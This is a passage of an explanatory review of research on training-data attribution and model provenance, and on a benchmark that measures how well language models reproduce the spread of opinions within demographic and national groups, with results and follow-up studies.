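A related use of random order may be more dependable, because the developer shuffles the training data itself and there is no doubt that the order is random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how a developer can prove that someone else's model derives from its own. Models remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so a link between the shuffled order and the other model's log-probabilities is strong evidence of copying. In tests on more than 40 modified versions of public models, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

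### Two kinds of source for an answer

The contamination test can show that a model trained on a file, but not that a particular answer came from that file. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) discusses what it means to give the source of an answer. Meister is the third author of the paper, which defines terms and reviews existing methods but has no experiments.

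The paper distinguishes two kinds of attribution. One, corroborative attribution, identifies sources that support a model's answer. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, a NASA page with the same figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the model trained on that page. The source may contain the answer's exact words, a paraphrase, or something that logically implies it. It would support the same answer from any other model equally well.

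A contributive source is a training document that helped cause the answer, as judged by comparison with a hypothetical model trained on the same data without that document. Most existing methods estimate how much removing the document would change the model's loss, a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model. Worledge and colleagues propose looking instead at the meaning of the answer the hypothetical model would give. If that model would output "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the exact figure no longer follows. If it would output "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because only the units have changed.

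A lawyer reviewing a rental contract drafted by a language model would need both kinds of source. The lawyer would want to know which training documents shaped the wording, since the model may have borrowed a clause from a contract written for another state. Checking that the clause is valid would also require current local laws, which may be newer than the model. Neither check can replace the other, because a clause from another state may happen to be legal, and one from a local contract may be out of date.

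Worledge and colleagues count an answer as memorized only if it exactly matches a document in the training data and that document strongly influenced the answer. A match alone isn't enough, because the model might have produced the same words without that document. By this standard, finding a leaked benchmark in the training data would not prove that the model had memorized any particular answer.

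The contributive half is much harder to put into practice. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers use approximations, which sometimes pick out documents unrelated to the answer's content. The definition also works poorly for well-known facts. The moon's diameter appears on so many web pages that removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so no single page would count as a cause even though the model clearly learned the figure from them. Data Shapley, one method for measuring contribution, partly avoids this by averaging a document's effect over many subsets of the training data, but that requires even more computation.

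## Measuring whether a language model reproduces a group's opinions

Meister, who has stated an interest in plural values, has also studied how software can represent people's values and opinions. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a commentary by 13 Stanford researchers including Meister and Hashimoto, proposes turning measurement scales from social science into instructions for a language model. The model could, for example, rate each post's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. A social media platform could use the ratings to decide which posts to show first.

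Meister's newest known paper, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), tests whether a language model can reproduce a group's opinions. Researchers increasingly use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying people to answer it. Many survey questions have no correct answer. In one US poll, 54.8% of respondents said that believing in God is important for being a good person, and 45.2% said it isn't. A model that always answers "important" agrees with the majority but leaves out the view of nearly half the respondents. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto therefore scored models on how closely their whole spread of answers matched the group's. They call a close match "distributional alignment".

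### How the benchmark works

The score for a question is the total variation distance between the group's answers and the model's estimate. It is half the sum of the differences in each answer's share, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (|real share of A − estimated share of A| + |real share of B − estimated share of B| + …)

Suppose 40% of a group choose answer A, 30% choose B, 20% choose C and 10% choose D, while the model estimates 25%, 20%, 45% and 10%. The differences are 15, 10, 25 and 0 percentage points. The distance is half their sum, 25 points or 0.25, which means a quarter of the group would have to change their answers to match the estimate. The benchmark averages this distance over all questions and groups, and lower scores are better.

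Meister and her coauthors preferred total variation to KL divergence, another common way to compare distributions, because KL divergence becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. However, total variation ignores the order of the answers, so a model that predicts "somewhat likely" when people said "very likely" gets the same score as one that predicts "very unlikely". Several later studies use Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale.

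Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models can simulate groups, and Meister and colleagues suspected that differences in method were partly responsible. Their benchmark varies how the model expresses the distribution of answers, how the prompt steers it toward a group, and what the questions are about.

A model can express a distribution in three ways. Earlier researchers usually read the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as its next token. The team also asked models to write a sequence of 30 sampled answers, such as "ABBBAABD", and counted the letters. Finally, they asked models to state the percentages directly.

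An experiment with a biased coin shows why this choice matters. The team told GPT-4 how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model should give "H" a probability of about 0.6, but the probabilities it gave were often far off. It came much closer when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages. Stating the percentages was easy, because the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt. The failure of the log-probabilities is more informative, because the model had been given the right figure. This failure doesn't undermine the contamination test, which uses log-probabilities only to compare different orders of the same text.

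The simpler of the two steering methods is a persona, an instruction such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." The other method, few-shot steering, adds five similar questions with the group's real answers. The team chose these by finding the ten most similar questions and keeping the five whose answer distributions were most distinct, so that a model couldn't do well just by copying the answers.

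The questions come from three datasets. OpinionQA draws on US polls by the Pew Research Center, and the team used 100 of its questions for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people. GlobalOpinionQA compares countries, and the team chose 100 of its questions on which countries strongly disagreed. For example, 67% of respondents in Japan called drinking alcohol morally acceptable, compared with 1% in Pakistan.

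The team built the third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, to test opinions that are less directly political. It covers 235 books that *The New York Times* picked as the best of the past two decades. Each of 346 annotators read summaries of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each book, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Some differences between the parties were predictable. Democrats were more interested than Republicans in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, while Republicans were more interested in *Washington's Crossing*, about the American Revolutionary War.

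### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

The five models in the main comparison are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the average distance over the three datasets and both steering methods. Anthropic didn't provide log-probabilities for its models.

| Model | Stated distribution | 30 sampled answers | Log-probabilities | Knowledge-to-simulation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
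| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share, has a distance of 0.363. All five models beat it when they stated a distribution or wrote sampled answers, but the three models with available log-probabilities did worse than it on that measure. Their log-probabilities put most of the weight on one or two answers. Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies based on log-probabilities underestimated models' knowledge of groups. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities reduced its distance to 0.273, about the same as for its sampled answers, but the team had to use the real survey results to decide how much to flatten them. The same adjustment helped Llama 3 much less,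 leaving its distance at 0.469.

Every model was also more accurate when it stated a distribution than when it wrote sampled answers. The team calls this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap and calculates it as the percentage increase in distance. For GPT-4, the distance rose from 0.229 to 0.278, a gap of about 21%.

Some of the gap is probably sampling noise, since 30 random draws from the group's real distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If this noise is independent of GPT-4's other errors, it would raise the distance from 0.229 to roughly 0.26, about half of the observed increase. The same calculation for Opus gives about 0.25, far below the actual 0.325, so noise can't explain the larger gaps.

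Steering had very different effects on political questions and on books. These are the distances for the two best models when they stated a distribution:

| Steering | OpinionQA, GPT-4 | OpinionQA, Opus | Books, GPT-4 | Books, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.452 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| Persona | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.285 |
| Persona and five examples | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
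| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Giving a model a persona cut the distance between its answers and the group's roughly in half on OpinionQA. On the book data, a persona made both models worse than a uniform guess, and even with five examples they did only slightly better than a uniform guess. Meister and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer when a question touches on values only indirectly.

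This conclusion is plausible, but the book data are too noisy to support it strongly. Only about 18 people from each group rated each book. Judging by the team's figure for 30 random draws, a sample of 18 would differ from the wider group by about 0.15 by chance. A model that perfectly estimated the opinions of Democrats in general would therefore still score about 0.15, which is close to the score for a uniform guess.

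On the questions about books, models steered by a persona also stereotyped Democrats as keener readers than they are. On average, the simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, while real Democrats gave those answers 33% and 12% of the time. Adding the five examples brought the models much closer to the real answers. People who estimated Democrats' answers made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree.

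For a human baseline, the team recruited crowd workers to estimate the distributions for OpinionQA and the books, with four people estimating each one. The team left out GlobalOpinionQA because the task would require detailed knowledge of each country. On OpinionQA and the books, the human estimates had an average distance of 0.250 from the actual distributions. GPT-4's average distance was 0.204 with stated distributions and 0.237 with sampled answers, and GPT-3.5's was 0.259 with stated distributions. People were not significantly better at estimating the views of their own group than those of the opposite group.

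### Using models in place of respondents

The main case for simulated respondents is that they are cheap and fast. A model is trained on text by a huge number of people, so it may have learned what many groups think. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a California voter who wants to know how a ballot measure is likely to do before there is much polling on it. The benchmark gives some support for such uses. On OpinionQA, Opus had a distance of only 0.146 when given five related results, which could be good enough for a first draft of a survey.

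Meister and colleagues are much more cautious. They point out that people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing party, so a model that guesses slightly better isn't much of an achievement. Nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people. They also decline to set a score at which a system becomes safe to use, because that depends on the context. They warn that easily steered models could help spread misinformation, persuade people or reinforce stereotypes, and that their benchmark might encourage people to replace human respondents with models.

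Meister and her coauthors acknowledge several limits of the benchmark. Opinions change after a survey, and respondents may give answers they think are socially acceptable. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what people think, and models sometimes express different opinions in longer answers. The benchmark covers few groups. The team selected OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA questions on which groups disagree, so the results probably overstate how much a persona would help on an ordinary survey.

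The team suggests that researchers who still want simulated respondents have the model state a distribution, then use an ordinary random number generator to draw answers from it. This avoids the model's trouble with sampling, but it works best for one question at a time. If a program draws each answer separately, the simulated people's opinions won't be connected the way real people's are. A simulated person who strongly supports gun control, for example, would be no more likely than any other to support a carbon tax.

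### Why models sample badly

Later work has confirmed that models describe distributions better than they sample from them, and has found a likely cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) mostly tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. They then gave it detailed personas and questions from OpinionQA, repeating each combination 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

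Combining one answer from each of 100 personas gave a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, while asking the model directly for the distribution gave 0.22. This difference is much larger than GPT-4's 21% gap in Meister's benchmark. One likely reason is that a model writing 30 answers in a row has its earlier answers in context and can vary the next one, which it can't do across separate calls.

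Jang and colleagues trace the problem largely to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one family of open models, the average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage. Training another model on trillions of additional non-instruction tokens did not have this effect. The models were also unreliable samplers before instruction tuning, so it seems to worsen an existing weakness. For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person, varying the wording and option order between calls reduced the error by 21%.

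*Speak vs. Know* (2026) raises an objection to relying on stated distributions. For a large fraction of questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest log-probability. A good score for stated percentages may therefore be weak evidence of how a simulated person will answer. This is a serious problem for simulations in which models play people who talk or make decisions, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to forecast a poll, since they can use the stated percentages directly.

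### Attempts to improve the match

Several research teams have improved the estimates by using real survey data. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared a model's estimates with real results and fitted a simple formula to correct them. If a model tends to estimate 60% when the real figure is nearer 40%, the formula lowers such estimates. They tested 15 models on three surveys and scored the match from 0 to 100. For the main models' stated distributions, the correction raised the average score from 81.1 to 86.2. Across all the methods, the average improvement was 16.3%. As few as one to ten real distributions could be enough to fit the formula. The match improved for some groups but got worse for others.

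Kambhatla and colleagues also found that telling a model which group to imagine hardly helped. For stated distributions, it raised the average score only from 80.1 to 81.1. Personas had a large effect on OpinionQA in Meister's benchmark, and the choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Meister's team used questions on which groups disagree, while Kambhatla and colleagues took two from each topic. If Democrats and Republicans answer a question similarly, telling a model which group to simulate does little to improve its score.

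Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, developed Evi-DA, a more elaborate version of few-shot steering. For each new question, the system finds related questions in the World Values Survey and the target country's answers to them. The model then judges which values each possible answer to the new question reflects, such as support for personal freedom, and uses these judgments and the survey results to estimate how the country's answers are distributed. The team also trained models to do both steps.

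On international polls, Evi-DA's average error was 44% lower than with log-probabilities and 33% lower than with stated distributions. Its error was larger on 200 newer questions about topics like music and food (0.23 against 0.16 in Jensen–Shannon divergence), but still lower than the other methods' error. On those questions, the extra training made two of the smaller models worse. The results support Meister's advice to give a model real answers to similar questions whenever they are available.

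Training a model directly on survey results also works, but it can have side effects. Jo trained a small Llama model on OpinionQA and reduced its average Wasserstein distance on new questions from about 0.22 to 0.13. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost much of its creative ability.

### Newer models

Newer models still have trouble representing groups. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared asking a model to answer as a person from a given country with asking it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction worked better for every model except Claude, for which the two were about equal. For GPT-5.4, the distance was 0.270 with prediction and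 0.313 with role-play. Each model gave only one answer per question, so even a perfect model couldn't have scored close to zero on questions that divide a country. The comparison still suggests that the wording of a persona prompt affects the result even when the group is the same.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. General-purpose models predicted the average person's behavior well but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained specifically on behavioral data reproduced these differences better but were often worse at predicting individuals' behavior.

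*Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that asking models to reason explicitly before answering a survey made their answer distributions less like those of real people, apparently because they committed to a single justification. A model's advantage over much simpler methods can be small. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with simple baselines based on the meaning of the text. All three models beat the baselines on one dataset. On the other, Mistral never clearly beat them, and GPT did so only when half of the answers were already known.
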